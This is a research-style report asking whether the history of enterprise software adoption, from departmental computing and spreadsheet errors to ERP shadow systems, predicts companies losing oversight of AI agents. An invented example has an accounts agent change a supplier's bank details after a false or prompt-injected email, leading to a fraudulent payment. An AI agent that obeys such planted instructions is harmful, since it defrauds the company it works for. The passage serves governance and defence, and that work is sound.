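# What enterprise software rollout history predicts about losing oversight of AI agents

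## The question, and what oversight of business software involves

Organisations use business software to keep their accounts, pay staff, track stock and record what they owe and to whom. Companies have adopted it in several waves since the 1970s, including departmental computers, spreadsheets, large shared systems for finance and purchasing, cloud subscriptions, and software bots, which are scripts that repeat fixed steps in other programs. With each wave, people worried that those formally responsible for the systems would lose track of them as they multiplied.

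AI agents are the newest wave. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or a command line. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes the loop. The agent takes in instructions, fetches further information based on them, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. It may call the model several times in the process. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text for a person to use, an agent can act on its own output.

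Companies are adopting AI agents team by team. The question is whether they will lose oversight of these agents, and how strongly the history of earlier business software suggests they will. Oversight means knowing which systems exist, who is responsible for each, what each is allowed to do and what each has done.

### An accounts team builds an agent

In an invented example, the accounts team of a manufacturing company spends its days on supplier emails. A clerk copies the figures from each email into the finance system, corrects the supplier's address or bank details if they have changed, and adds the invoice to a list of payments that a manager releases on Thursdays. One of the clerks sets up an agent to read the emails, update the supplier records and prepare the payments, which the manager still releases. The team is pleased because the agent clears its backlog.

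Software companies sell similar agents. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes one that monitors a mailbox, extracts the details from attached invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice for a person to review. The agent can create a record for a new supplier, but the record stays blocked until a member of staff clears it, because companies usually check a new supplier's bank account by telephoning its finance department. An administrator assigns the agent's permissions, and only users with a specific permission named in Microsoft's setup instructions can configure it. The clerk's agent has whichever of these safeguards the clerk thought to add.

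The finance system in the example is an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system: one shared system for finance, purchasing, payroll, stock and similar work. *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* (Davenport, 1998) describes its core as a single database that feeds every department's applications, so that information entered in one place updates related information everywhere else. For example, when a sales representative in Paris accepts an order, the system reserves materials, schedules a factory in Taiwan and credits the commission. The shared database also makes the accounts team's work riskier, because a new bank account number in a supplier's record affects every later payment to that supplier, whichever department ordered the goods.

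### Four questions about the agent

The clerk and the manager know that the agent exists, but does anyone whose job covers the company's systems as a whole? If nobody does, the agent is shadow IT, technology that staff use for work without the knowledge or approval of the central IT department. *Shadow IT*, guidance published in 2023 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), refers to "unknown assets" and stresses that malice is rarely the reason for them. Staff struggle to finish a task with the approved tools, or find the process for requesting something better too slow. Some don't realise that they are introducing a risk.

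The clerk hid nothing. The IT department received no request because setting up the agent required no purchase or installation. The department may even have approved the platform the clerk used. It could then know how many employees hold a licence without knowing that one of them has built an agent that edits bank details.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends that each tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. COSO is a joint body of five American accounting and auditing associations, and auditors widely use its framework for internal control. In the accounts team, the authority and the accountability belong to different people. The clerk can rewrite the agent's instructions but isn't responsible for the company's payments as a whole. The finance director is responsible for them but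 could not find the instructions. When the clerk moves to another department, the agent keeps running, and each person who might own it would, if asked, sincerely name someone else.

The agent is instructed to update a supplier's record when that supplier reports a change, but its permissions can allow far more. It can do whatever the account it works through allows, and if that account is the clerk's own, this may include changing any supplier's bank details at any time. Nobody notices the difference as long as the emails the agent receives are ordinary.

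But suppose a message arrives in a supplier's name, asking for future payments to go to a new account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent inside an email, but here a simple false request might be enough. The agent updates the record, and on Thursday the manager sees a familiar name beside a plausible amount and releases the money. The company had a safeguard against this called segregation of duties, which splits a sensitive task so that no single person or account can complete it alone. The task is still formally split, because a person releases every payment, but the manager was checking amounts and assumed a colleague had already checked the account number.

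Tightening the permissions is harder than it sounds. Security staff try to give any user "least privilege", meaning no more access than the task needs. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to do this for an agent when the company deploying it may not be able to fully predict which actions it will need to take.

A company that wants to know what the agent has done can check the ERP system's log, which shows that the supplier's account number changed on a Tuesday morning. If the agent was working through the clerk's login, the log shows the clerk's name, as it would if the clerk had typed the change. It does not contain the email that prompted the change or the instructions in force that day, which the clerk has since rewritten twice. An investigator could therefore establish what happened to the record but not why. Booth and colleagues propose linking every action to the agent's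 own identity, and the agent to a particular user. COSO recommends that, for uses with significant effects, companies keep the prompts, the outputs and the version of the model. The accounts team has no such records because nobody had a reason to create them.

A company can answer some of these questions and not others. Its inventory, a maintained record of its systems with their owners, purposes and permissions, may name a former employee as the agent's owner. Or the company may keep excellent logs of an agent that nobody outside the accounts team has heard of, so no one thinks to read them. Official guidance separates these questions to some extent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers privilege risks and accountability risks under different headings, and Booth and colleagues treat identification, authorization, delegation and logging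 as distinct areas of work.

Their project, however, focuses on agents inside enterprises because organisations can maintain more control and visibility there. This reasoning nearly assumes an answer to the first question. A standard for giving agents identities helps with the agents that someone submits for one. COSO does address agents that nobody submits, recommending periodic scans or surveys to find "shadow AI", its term for AI that runs outside formal IT oversight.

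### Authority, control and dependency

The clerk gave the agent authority that belonged to the company. Delegated authority is permission to act that a person or organisation passes to software or to another person. Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, a British government reference, gives an example from public finance, a standing authorisation that lets a public body spend money without first asking the Treasury for specific approval. Delegation saves time because nobody has to ask on each occasion. The Treasury's delegation comes with a letter. In the accounts team, the company authorises the clerk to maintain supplier records, presumably in a job description, and the clerk then passes that authority on to the agent without any document. The company may never have considered whether the clerk was entitled to do so.

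Oversight is also narrower than internal control, though the two are easily confused. An internal control is a rule, check or system setting meant to prevent or detect error and fraud, such as the manager's release of payments on Thursdays. Accountants also use the phrase for the whole system of such controls. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, from the US government's audit office, GAO, describes a system of rules, processes and procedures that serves efficiency, accurate reporting and compliance with the law. COSO's formal definition is of a system that provides only "reasonable assurance", which means that some errors will get through.

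A company could answer all four questions about an agent that makes bad payments every week, or be unable to answer any of them about an agent that has never made a mistake. Because a company can lose oversight without yet losing money, counts of fraud or accounting error measure that loss only indirectly. Oversight matters because control depends on it. People cannot test a check on a system they have never heard of, or withdraw a permission they do not know exists.

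Other processes can also come to rely on the agent. Suppose it saves a list of upcoming payments in a shared folder, and an analyst in another department builds the company's cash forecast on that list. Neither of them records this, so the forecast now has an undocumented dependency, which means that one process or system relies on another without any record of the link. If the IT department later discovers the agent and sensibly switches it off, the forecast will keep using an old list, and the first sign of trouble may be a shortage of cash. COSO gives a similar example, in which a haulage company changes the layout of its data and fuel surcharges drop out of its customer's cost reports without warning.

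COSO therefore wants dependencies in the inventory. Yet the sample entry in the same document, for a tool that extracts data from invoices, lists neither dependencies nor permissions. It gives a department as the owner, along with a purpose, a data source, a model, a place of deployment and a rating of importance. A company that filled in the same form for the clerk's agent would know that the agent existed and which department to call, but not that the agent could change bank details.

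### Central rollout and piecemeal adoption

A company can adopt software through one large decision or many small ones. In a central rollout, senior managers choose a system, give it a budget and a project team, and move whole departments onto it. In piecemeal adoption, each team picks up software as it needs it. The clerk's agent is an example of piecemeal adoption.

Companies usually know about the software they roll out centrally, but the typical problem is that it doesn't fit how they work. Davenport observed that companies once chose software to suit their way of working, but with an ERP system the business often has to change to suit the software. He imagines a manufacturer that delivers spare parts 25% faster than its competitors, often by bypassing its own formal procedures. A system that enforces those procedures could lose it the customers who pay for the speed. Some executives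 wanted software to enforce procedures. One, at a semiconductor company, planned to use SAP's software as "a battering ram to make our culture less autonomous". A central rollout also concentrates risk, since one wrong setting can affect every department that shares the system.

When a company adopts software piecemeal, the tools tend to fit the work well because the people who do the work choose them. Any single failure is also likely to be small. But no single decision is large enough to prompt a review, so the company can accumulate two hundred unrecorded systems without anyone having decided to have that many.

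The two patterns reinforce each other. When a central system does not suit a department, the department may keep its old program and connect it to the new one through an interface, which Davenport describes as costly and says dilutes the benefits of integration. Alternatively, its staff may quietly find other software. To prevent this, NCSC advises organisations to avoid unnecessary lockdowns and to have a simple, quick process for requests.

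Agents can arrive by either route. A company that switches on Microsoft's product for its whole finance department is carrying out a small central rollout, so the history of ERP projects is the natural comparison. A spreadsheet or a cloud subscription is a better comparison for the clerk's agent. Even a spotless record of large software projects is weak evidence that a company can keep track of what its clerks build.

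### What a prediction from history needs

Predicting what will happen with agents from what happened with earlier software requires a cause that both share, because similarities alone are easy to find. For example, ordinary employees can make both spreadsheets and agents, but agents also send emails. The obvious candidate for a shared cause is that employees can obtain a tool that solves their problem sooner than the centre can assess it or offer an alternative. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects unapproved AI use to persist because staff adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* adds that staff turn to such tools when approved ones do not meet their needs or policies are unclear, which is close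 to what the agency wrote about shadow IT in general three years earlier.

An agency can give the same diagnosis twice and still have been wrong the first time. Confirming the diagnosis requires evidence that the cause operated in the earlier periods. A list of systems that escaped notice is weak evidence, since they might have escaped because IT departments were short of staff or because the company had just bought another company. Comparing organisations in which the supposed cause was stronger or weaker, or following one organisation after it sped up its approvals, would provide better evidence. The surviving record also overrepresents failures. A spreadsheet that IT doesn't know about may end up in an audit report if it corrupts the accounts, but it leaves no trace if it works for ten years and falls out of use when its author retires.

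The last requirement is a check on what has changed. Some differences between agents and earlier software make this check harder, and others make it easier. A software bot follows static logic, as COSO notes, so anyone able to read its script could in principle work out what it would do. Generative AI is probabilistic. Microsoft explains that its agent's steps are not hardcoded and that the AI decides each one from the context. Someone who reads such an agent's instructions can form an expectation of what it will do, but only its permissions set a firm limit. A supplier's update to the underlying model can also alter the agent's behaviour without anyone in the accounts team changing anything.

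Other changes may make oversight easier. An agent that calls a model over a network leaves traffic that someone could look for, unlike a 1980s spreadsheet that sat on a single machine. COSO suggests that generative AI can also do monitoring and documentation that would otherwise be impractical at scale.

A prediction could therefore hold for one part of oversight and fail for another. For example, companies might get better at discovering that agents exist but worse at saying what those agents are allowed to do. This report compares each period, from the 1970s to December 2026, on the same four questions because a single answer on whether history is repeating itself would hide such differences.

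## Departments get their own computing, 1970s to 2000

In 1974 Cyrus Gibson and Richard Nolan predicted that computing would spread through a company faster than its managers learned to control it, that managers would then tighten control, and that the company would eventually find a balance. The idea came from an article Nolan had written a year earlier after studying three firms, and it became the best-known account of how computing grows in organisations.

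### The stage model and its critics

Nolan plotted the firms' computing budgets over time and saw an S-shaped curve that rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. He treated the bends in the curve as boundaries between stages. King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, trace the model through its successive versions. In the first stage, initiation, a company automates a few basic tasks with little planning. In the second, contagion, users expect a great deal and costs climb until they alarm top management. In the third, control, managers centralise computing, set standards for programming and documentation, and charge departments for what they use. These controls are often so strict that worthwhile projects stop. In the last, integration, managers loosen the controls enough for people to benefit from computing without runaway costs.

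King and Kraemer doubted that a budget could represent changes in technology, strategy and management practice, and later the organisation's learning as well, as Nolan used it to do. He did not explain why one number should track them all. In California's local governments, computing costs tended to rise in a straight line rather than a curve. The levelling off that Nolan predicted also did not happen. He acknowledged this in 1979, attributed it partly to new technology, and extended the model to six stages. King and Kraemer thought he was rewriting his premises to fit a changed conclusion.

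Other researchers' tests also failed to support the model. A study of 273 organisations did not find the more formal data administration that the model predicted for mature departments. King and Kraemer's study of 56 cities in ten countries found that the cities with the most "mature" policies had the most problems with computing, though the problems may have led cities to adopt those policies. *A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis* (Benbasat and colleagues, 1984) reviewed seven empirical studies and concluded that they cast considerable doubt on the model.

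Organisations tend to acquire computing first and write rules for it later, usually because something has gone wrong. This sequence has no fixed timetable. King and Kraemer thought that most computing policies were probably reactive, and they found many of Nolan's descriptions of the past insightful. But the evidence gave no reason to think that control must follow adoption, or that it works once introduced.

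### Users stop waiting

*The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) applied the model again, to employees outside the computing department who ran, and sometimes wrote, their own programs. It placed six of the seven companies it studied in the contagion stage. The first completed case was a manufacturer it called APEX, where staff shared a central computer through terminals, an arrangement known as timesharing. In the early 1970s this kind of use took up none of the company's operating budget for data processing. By the time of the study it took up a quarter, and the system had more than 3,000 users.

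Rockart and Flannery interviewed about thirty users, all of whom gave the slowness of the official computing department as a major reason for doing their own computing. One programmer said that a request to the department would wait at least eight months before development began. In INPUT's *Controlling User-Operated Systems and Equipment* (1981), a market research report based on interviews at 30 organisations, about 80% of respondents said that users had not wanted to wait for help. These answers support the idea that the central department loses track of systems when employees can get a tool sooner than it can supply one. However, people were explaining their own side's behaviour, and neither study compared slow computing departments with fast ones.

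Some of the programs at APEX became important. One employee maintained a model that turned the company's budget plan into sales targets for each region. Regional analysts wrote their own programs to break the targets down by branch, and the results fed into the sales staff's bonus system. If any step had failed, the sales staff would have had no targets, yet the model lacked adequate documentation.

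APEX had documentation standards, but they applied only to systems that were "critical to the business". The user decided which systems those were, so people rarely invoked the standards. Even when professional programmers had documented a system properly, a user who took it over didn't have to keep the documents up to date, and typically didn't.

INPUT's interviews show that the central departments knew little about their users' own systems. Of the 30 respondents, 26 could not readily say what users were spending on these systems, and three had never tried to keep track. The others relied on budget reviews, purchasing reports and, in some cases, word of mouth. Two respondents had compiled lists of what their users were doing, and added to them when the interviewer mentioned systems they had missed. Some users had called their computers "statistical analyzers" or "pipeline controllers" so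 that the purchase would not go to the people who reviewed computers.

Twelve of the 30 organisations had introduced or strengthened controls. Three-quarters of these rated budget and financial reviews highly effective, but only a quarter rated technical standards that way. INPUT acknowledged that the ratings were subjective. It also found the most problems at the eight organisations without controls, the reverse of what King and Kraemer saw in their cities. Again, the direction of cause is unclear, and INPUT warned that users under strict controls might have unmet needs they did not mention.

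Budget reviews could reveal a minicomputer or an outside computing service because somebody had to pay for it. Their more basic limitation was that they were much less useful for revealing what people built after the purchase. In the 1980s, the personal computer made that kind of building cheap.

### Support centres and written policies

Companies also tried helping users, mainly through information centres. These were support groups, often walk-in offices, where employees could get training and learn to write simple programs. *Information Centers* (Carr, 1987) traces them to IBM in the mid-1970s, when the company's own computing staff could not keep up with requests for new systems. The centres gave users a legitimate alternative to waiting for central staff to build a system. They also gave central staff a chance to hear what users were building, although visits were voluntary.

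By 1988, 58% of large companies had a separate unit for this kind of support, according to a survey cited in *End-user computing support and management* (Guimaraes and Pickett, 1994). INPUT (1985) had forecast that these centres would disappear, and the Butler Cox Foundation (1990) reported that corporate managers were starting to question their commercial value. But a 1990 survey, also cited by Guimaraes and Pickett, found that only 6% of organisations had disbanded their centre, while 58% were keeping one.

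Companies that helped employees use personal computers did not necessarily check the work done on them. Laudon (1985), in *From PC's to Managerial Workstations*, surveyed offices at 25 of the largest users of personal computers in finance, including 11 large banks. More than half trained their users, suggested applications and kept shared libraries. The least common practices were checking the data, checking the programs and formulas, and reviewing the documentation, even though financial firms have obvious reasons to care about wrong numbers.

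Laudon also tested whether organisations learn control with time, as the stage model would suggest, and found that they did not seem to. Less experienced offices were more likely to follow four of the seven management practices in the survey. Offices that had networked many of their computers did more checking than those with standalone machines, though a company that was already well managed might have been quicker to build a network. The survey covered only 25 organisations, and Laudon called the results exploratory. Still, they are some evidence that control came from deliberate management rather than the passage of time.

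Laudon cites a trade magazine's survey of data processing managers at 2,000 organisations, in which only a quarter knew where all of their organisation's personal computers were. According to research cited by Guimaraes and Pickett, fewer than 60% of Fortune 500 companies and fewer than 8% of all American companies had even a minimal set of written policies on microcomputers in the early 1980s.

Galletta and Hufnagel (1992) surveyed information systems executives at 107 Fortune 1000 companies by post about how well people followed computing policies. The executives reported the highest compliance where policies were comprehensive and restrictive and the company formally monitored compliance. This is evidence that written rules work better when someone checks that people follow them. But executives responsible for a policy are not neutral judges of how well it works, and they can report only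 on the computing they know about. Bureaucratic firms were also the most likely to write strict policies, and their employees may already have been more used to following rules.

*Successful Implementation of End-User Computing*, a study of ten large firms, found that firms often tightened control when top managers worried about whether the spending was justified, and that this could make users less satisfied. Dissatisfied users were the ones who had started buying their own computers.

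### Spreadsheets and their errors

The spreadsheet is the best-measured case of software that spread team by team. It is a grid of cells, some containing numbers and others formulas that calculate from other cells. An analyst with a personal computer can build one in an afternoon without asking anyone, and a colleague can copy it in a few seconds.

Spreadsheets quickly became important to the organisations that used them. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a study that rated 46% of one organisation's 402 non-trivial spreadsheets as important or very important. In a survey of 256 spreadsheet developers, 42% said the chief executive was the most senior person using their spreadsheet's results.

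Spreadsheets also multiplied. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports a later count that found 65,806 spreadsheets on departmental servers in just two organisations. Researchers gained another collection when legal proceedings after the collapse of the energy company Enron made its files public. Hermans and Murphy-Hill analysed 9,120 Enron spreadsheets that contained formulas and counted 20,277,835 formula cells, an average of about 2,200 each. Many of those cells were probably copies of one formula down a column, but the spreadsheets were still substantial programs, written mostly by people who would not have called themselves programmers.

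Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has spent decades compiling evidence on how often such programs are wrong. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets from problems with known answers, and on average 3.9% of their cells contained errors. Panko's 2016 paper also combines six audits covering 85 spreadsheets in actual use. The auditors, who spent several days on some of the spreadsheets, found errors in 94% of them.

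The 94% figure depends on which audits are included. Panko's 2000 paper also counted a 1987 audit that found serious errors in 21% of 19 spreadsheets and a 1992 audit that found errors in 11% of 273, which brought the overall figure down to 24%. Panko argued that the older methods probably missed most errors, and the 1992 auditors reported only errors large enough to require additional tax. This is a fair reason to prefer the newer audits, but several of those came from commercial auditing firms, whose clients presumably sent them spreadsheets that were large, important or already causing worry. The 94% is therefore probably a good guide to large working spreadsheets but not to the average office spreadsheet.

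Most of the spreadsheet errors were not disasters. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors (2008)* notes that audits have found significant errors in many spreadsheets but "show stopper" errors in only about 5%. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context (2008)* reports errors in 3.03% of the non-empty cells in a company's workbooks, but no hugely wrong results. It also reports many weaknesses that could produce wrong numbers the next time somebody changed a workbook.

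### How small error rates add up

Suppose a spreadsheet contains 100 different formulas, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. That rate is within the range *Correctness is not enough (2008)* gives for audits of working spreadsheets, 0.38% to 2.5% of cells. If an error in one formula doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The spreadsheet therefore has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

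In general, with an error rate *p* and *n* different formulas, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the same 100 formulas, an error rate of 1% gives a 63% chance. An error rate of 0.4% gives 33%, so a person who gets 99.6% of formulas right would still produce a faulty spreadsheet about a third of the time.

Real errors are not fully independent. A wrong formula copied down a column produces many wrong cells. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics (2009)* describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets, from organisations including a bank and a college, in which each mistake affected about ten cells on average. If 2% of cells are wrong but each mistake affects ten cells, the chance of a new mistake is only about 0.2% per cell, and a sheet with 100 cells has roughly an 18% chance of containing one. The calculation should therefore use distinct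 formulas rather than all cells, and count a copied mistake once. Authors also vary, and if careless people make most of the errors, more spreadsheets will be free of errors than the calculation predicts. After both corrections, a sheet with thousands of formulas still has a high chance of containing an error, even at very low error rates.

### What a second look finds

A company might accept that people make errors and rely on someone else to catch them. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them spreadsheets with known errors and counting how many they find. In the experiments that Panko reviewed in 2000, people working alone found about half, and experienced developers did no better. By 2016 Panko had results from nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60% on average. In one of the tests, experienced developers looked for 14 errors of varying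 difficulty. Three of the errors were each missed by more than 90% of the participants, and nobody found all 14.

Groups find more errors than individuals, at least in ordinary programming. According to the studies Panko cites, a single inspector finds 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of software, while a team going through it line by line finds around 80%. Working in groups can also reduce errors when people build spreadsheets. In one experiment, 86% of the spreadsheets that students built alone contained errors, compared with 27% of those built in groups of three. In an earlier experiment, pairs made fewer errors per cell than individuals, but nearly the same share of their spreadsheets contained errors (78%, compared with 79% for individuals).

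In offices, the usual check was much weaker than any of these. People looked over the results to see whether they seemed reasonable, as the manager in the accounts team does when releasing payments on Thursdays. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that doesn't cure anything. Cell protection, another simple safeguard, stops users from typing a number over a formula. The typed number may be right that day but wrong for the next user, and nothing on the sheet shows that it replaced a formula. About 30% of spreadsheets at an Australian mining company contained this mistake, but surveys found cell protection in no more than half of spreadsheets.

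Panko blames overconfidence for the lack of testing. In one experiment, the developers' median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. Several studies also found that companies had few controls over spreadsheets, and that most of those were informal. Some of this neglect may have been sensible, because if only one spreadsheet in twenty contained a serious error, inspecting all of them cell by cell would have cost a great deal to prevent a few losses. But a company could judge this only if it knew which spreadsheets it had and which decisions depended on them.

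Spreadsheets therefore never really reached Nolan's control stage in this period. Companies tightened budgets and approved equipment, but they left the formulas mostly unchecked for two decades. After 2002, legal requirements led companies to control some of the spreadsheets used to prepare their accounts more closely.

### The Year 2000 lists

The fixed deadline of the year 2000 did more than experience had to make organisations find out what software they were running. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. Before organisations could repair these programs, they had to find them, including ones that departments had written years earlier and forgotten.

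In a 1997 guide, GAO advised US federal agencies to make an agency-wide inventory of their systems before repairing them. Agencies were to rank the systems by importance and identify the links through which they exchanged data, because a repaired system could still receive a bad date from an unrepaired one. Such an inventory was close to the record of dependencies that APEX had lacked.

Even organisations used to keeping records had difficulty making the lists. The Defense Department already had a central database of its systems, but GAO reviewed it in 1997 and found it too incomplete and inaccurate to rely on for the repair effort.

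After January 2000 the lists no longer had a deadline, and a new system or link could make them wrong within weeks. In 2002 Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to keep an inventory of their major systems and the connections between them, and to update it at least once a year. Private companies had no equivalent general duty, and it is much harder to establish how many kept updating their lists.

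## ERP rollouts and the shadow systems around them, 1990s to 2000s

A company that had tracked down its scattered departmental programs to prepare for the year 2000 could keep listing them or try to replace them with one shared ERP system. By early 2000, ERP suppliers were earning more than $20 billion a year, according to a figure cited in *Why Do Shadow Systems Exist after an ERP Implementation?* (Behrens and Sedera, 2004). If everyone worked in the same system, the company would have one list of users, one set of permissions and one log. But researchers who visited organisations after the changeover found staff sharing logins, keeping stock records in spreadsheets and building whole systems alongside the official one.

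### How an ERP system centralises authority

Because departments share an ERP system's database, the company has to decide who may see or change which records, usually by defining roles. A role, or access profile, lists the screens, data and transactions available to a group of users. *ERP Use, Control and Drift*, a doctoral thesis (Ignatiadis, 2007), describes how roles worked at the British train maintenance business of Alstom, a French rail company that used SAP's software. Purchasing staff could not open the screens for sales prices or warehousing. Finance staff could look at purchase orders but not change them. The software now enforced segregation of duties, which had once depended on people following a rule.

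Roles also included spending limits, which generally rose with seniority. Junior purchasing staff could order up to £1,000 of goods a day. Some actions needed approval from another department. Warehouse staff who counted fewer parts than the system showed could not correct the record until finance staff authorised the change, because stock has a value in the accounts. SAP checked some entries automatically and stopped users from entering the same invoice twice. It also recorded the username, date and time of each transaction.

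This gives a lot of power to whoever controls the settings. At Alstom, a central team in Paris decided how much access each kind of user could have. A British employee who needed more had to ask the site manager, who passed the request to a support team in Birmingham, which referred any substantial change to Paris. One shift planner had the information SAP needed and knew how to enter it, but somebody had decided only one person in the company should have that access.

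### Customisations and interfaces

A company that dislikes how its ERP system works can change it. Some changes are easy, such as adjusting a setting or rearranging a screen. Others involve rewriting program code or building new approval steps. Huber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2016) note in *The Relation of Shadow Systems and ERP Systems* that most changes take moderate to heavy effort. An interviewee in Behrens and Sedera's study said developers also had to reapply their changes every time the supplier upgraded the software.

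*Just in Time or Just in Case* (Kerr and Houghton, 2010) describes a large Australian transport utility, under the pseudonym Utilcom, that tried both heavy customisation and none. Utilcom had spent so much on adapting SAP's R/2 system that it was one of the last companies to move to the newer version, R/3. It moved in 2005, after SAP said it would stop supporting R/2, and this time decided to change its working practices to suit the software. That made future upgrades easier, but staff whose work did not fit R/3 could no longer expect the company to adapt the software for them.

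Interfaces that pass data between the ERP system and other programs create another kind of dependency, because a change at either end can break them. Companies can have people copy the data instead, but people can miss entries. Some of Alstom's customers required it to record repairs in Ravers, a system that much of the British rail industry used, while Alstom needed the same records in SAP. Alstom decided that an automatic link was too expensive, so staff entered the data twice, on night shifts when one person might open and close about 60 service orders. They often forgot one of the two systems, and somebody then had to compare the data from both in Excel.

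Ravers did not record who made an entry or when. Alstom could have two records of the same repair, only one of them traceable to a user, and the two might disagree.

### Workarounds inside the system

Companies often install ERP systems to gain more control over their data and operations. Ignatiadis and Nandhakumar (2009), in *The Effect of ERP System Workarounds on Organizational Control*, argue that users can reduce that control by creating workarounds or bypassing the software's controls. The thesis on Alstom shows how this happened in daily work.

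The materials workshop at Alstom's Manchester depot had about ten SAP users, four or five of whom were on duty at any time and shared one terminal. Each had a username and password, but the first to arrive stayed logged in for the whole shift and the others used that login. They said that logging out and in again took too long when they were busy. The log therefore recorded everyone's work under one person's name, and that person could truthfully say that any mistake might have been anyone's. Some users had wider permissions than the rest, and whoever used the terminal under their login had those permissions too.

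An inventory planner at Alstom was nervous about SAP because it required "your name against everything, every time". In the Manchester workshop, the name recorded was often wrong, but managers there did not mind much because they cared more about how much work the group had done than who had done it.

Elsewhere in the company, people had their own computers and rarely used one another's accounts. The comparison is rough, since the workshop staff also did different jobs, but it suggests that the sharing came more from a shortage of terminals than from a general disregard for the rules. If so, a few more computers would probably have improved the log more than a stricter password policy.

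Permissions were often too narrow or too broad. Ignatiadis found that Alstom had no company rules for setting up roles. Some employees could not view contracts they used regularly, while others could carry out transactions unrelated to their jobs. One cause was that SAP offered either full access to the master list of materials or none, so workshop staff who only needed to look something up could also change the list. In other cases the company had set permissions carelessly. For example, a user in Birmingham could book parts out of another site's stock, although SAP could have prevented this.

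Staff used their extra access mostly because a customer was waiting and the colleague who should have made the entry would have taken longer. The extra access also let people cover for sick colleagues at other sites, a benefit the designers of the roles had not planned.

Spending limits left a different sort of gap. Junior purchasing staff usually ordered £2,000 to £3,000 of goods a week, but their limit of £1,000 a day allowed up to £7,000. Ignatiadis describes this as a possibility and does not report that anyone did it. Alstom relied on trust and supervision to prevent it.

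Some strict controls made the records worse. Finance staff did not always authorise corrections to the stock figures, because the paperwork was missing or they paid the request too little attention. After two counting periods, SAP no longer accepted the correction. Parts that were on the shelf but not in the system could then leave the shelf without any record.

Staff also exported data from SAP to Excel because they found SAP's standard reports poor. Once the data was in Excel, SAP's permissions and log no longer applied. One of the employees responsible for improving the use of SAP worried that two people could bring different figures from the same source to the same meeting.

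### A class list in 26 steps

The workarounds at Alstom mostly used tools the company already had, but staff at Central Queensland University in Australia built new ones. The university moved its student records to PeopleSoft, another ERP system, in July 2001 and its finances in August. Behrens and Sedera interviewed eleven people there and collected 27 documents, including emails, business cases and outside evaluations.

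Getting a list of the students in a class took 26 steps in two applications, as the university's support staff confirmed. Sometimes the system was down and nobody could get a list at all. Requests for improvements went through formal analysis and programming, and a member of the support division said a request could take six months or a year, or never get a response.

At the end of 2001 the state government gave the university a qualified audit, which means that the auditors had reservations about its accounts. In 2002 the university made fixing the problem a priority and put the available resources into improving PeopleSoft, so the division delayed the academics' requests. This effort to repair the official controls probably encouraged people to build tools outside them.

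The study concentrated on three of these tools. One faculty's web team built a site where staff could see enrolment data. An individual made "Pete's tracker", which tracked an academic's consulting income. The third, a reporting tool called Impromptu, belonged to the central IT division, and some interviewees weren't sure it counted as a shadow system. Like the other two, it filled a gap in PeopleSoft, but people accepted it because it was in the central division. A member of the division admitted that people questioned why the faculty had built its own system but not why the division had.

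Behrens and Sedera attribute all three tools to a "gap" between what people needed and what the ERP system provided. When the gap was wide enough, someone built a shadow system, and the available resources and support determined what kind. This is plausible, but it comes close to saying that people build the tools they lack. The study also cannot show which conditions mattered most, because the researchers recorded slow processes, hostile relations between departments, poorly fitting software and unreliable service in all three cases.

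Other universities had similar problems with accounting. EDUCAUSE, an association for computing in higher education, described departments with their own sophisticated accounting systems. These systems met many local needs, but they could amount to a second set of books, which staff had to reconcile with the official accounts every month and every year.

### Hidden stock at a transport utility

Kerr, Houghton and Burgess (2007), in *Power Relationships that Lead to the Development of Feral Systems*, studied Utilcom, which had more than 13,000 employees. They use the term "feral system" for a computer system that employees develop without management's approval, to help with their work and get around the official systems. They conducted 31 interviews before the company introduced SAP R/3 and 16 a year afterwards. One researcher also spent three months at headquarters and took the same SAP training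 as the staff.

One analyst had to tell customers when their goods would arrive. SAP recorded a delivery only after staff at the destination had acknowledged it, which was too late to be useful. The analyst therefore tracked the supplier's dispatch faxes in a spreadsheet and checked them against emails if something went wrong. Kerr and colleagues suspected that people who complained about missing functions often didn't know what SAP could do. That may well be true, since some employees got through training by repeatedly pressing the return key until the session ended.

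Middle managers also kept "grass stocks", their name for spare parts that they stored outside the warehouses for emergencies and recorded in spreadsheets or databases separate from the ERP system. The general manager of the supply division estimated that there was a great deal of this hidden stock. Kerr and Houghton say that it led the company to keep ordering too much, and that any forecast based on the central figures would be wrong because those figures were incomplete.

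The managers could have entered the parts in SAP, but they hid them because they wanted spares at hand when something broke, and informal rewards at the company encouraged them to keep extra stock. The central system supported a policy of holding as little stock as possible, so the managers might have lost the parts if they had recorded them. A faster IT department would not have solved this problem.

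Kerr and colleagues attribute feral systems mainly to power. Operational managers believed that finance managers had insisted on SAP for accounting reasons, and that the software it replaced, from a local firm called Mincom, had suited operational work better. The researchers argue that the operational managers then worked together to regain some control.

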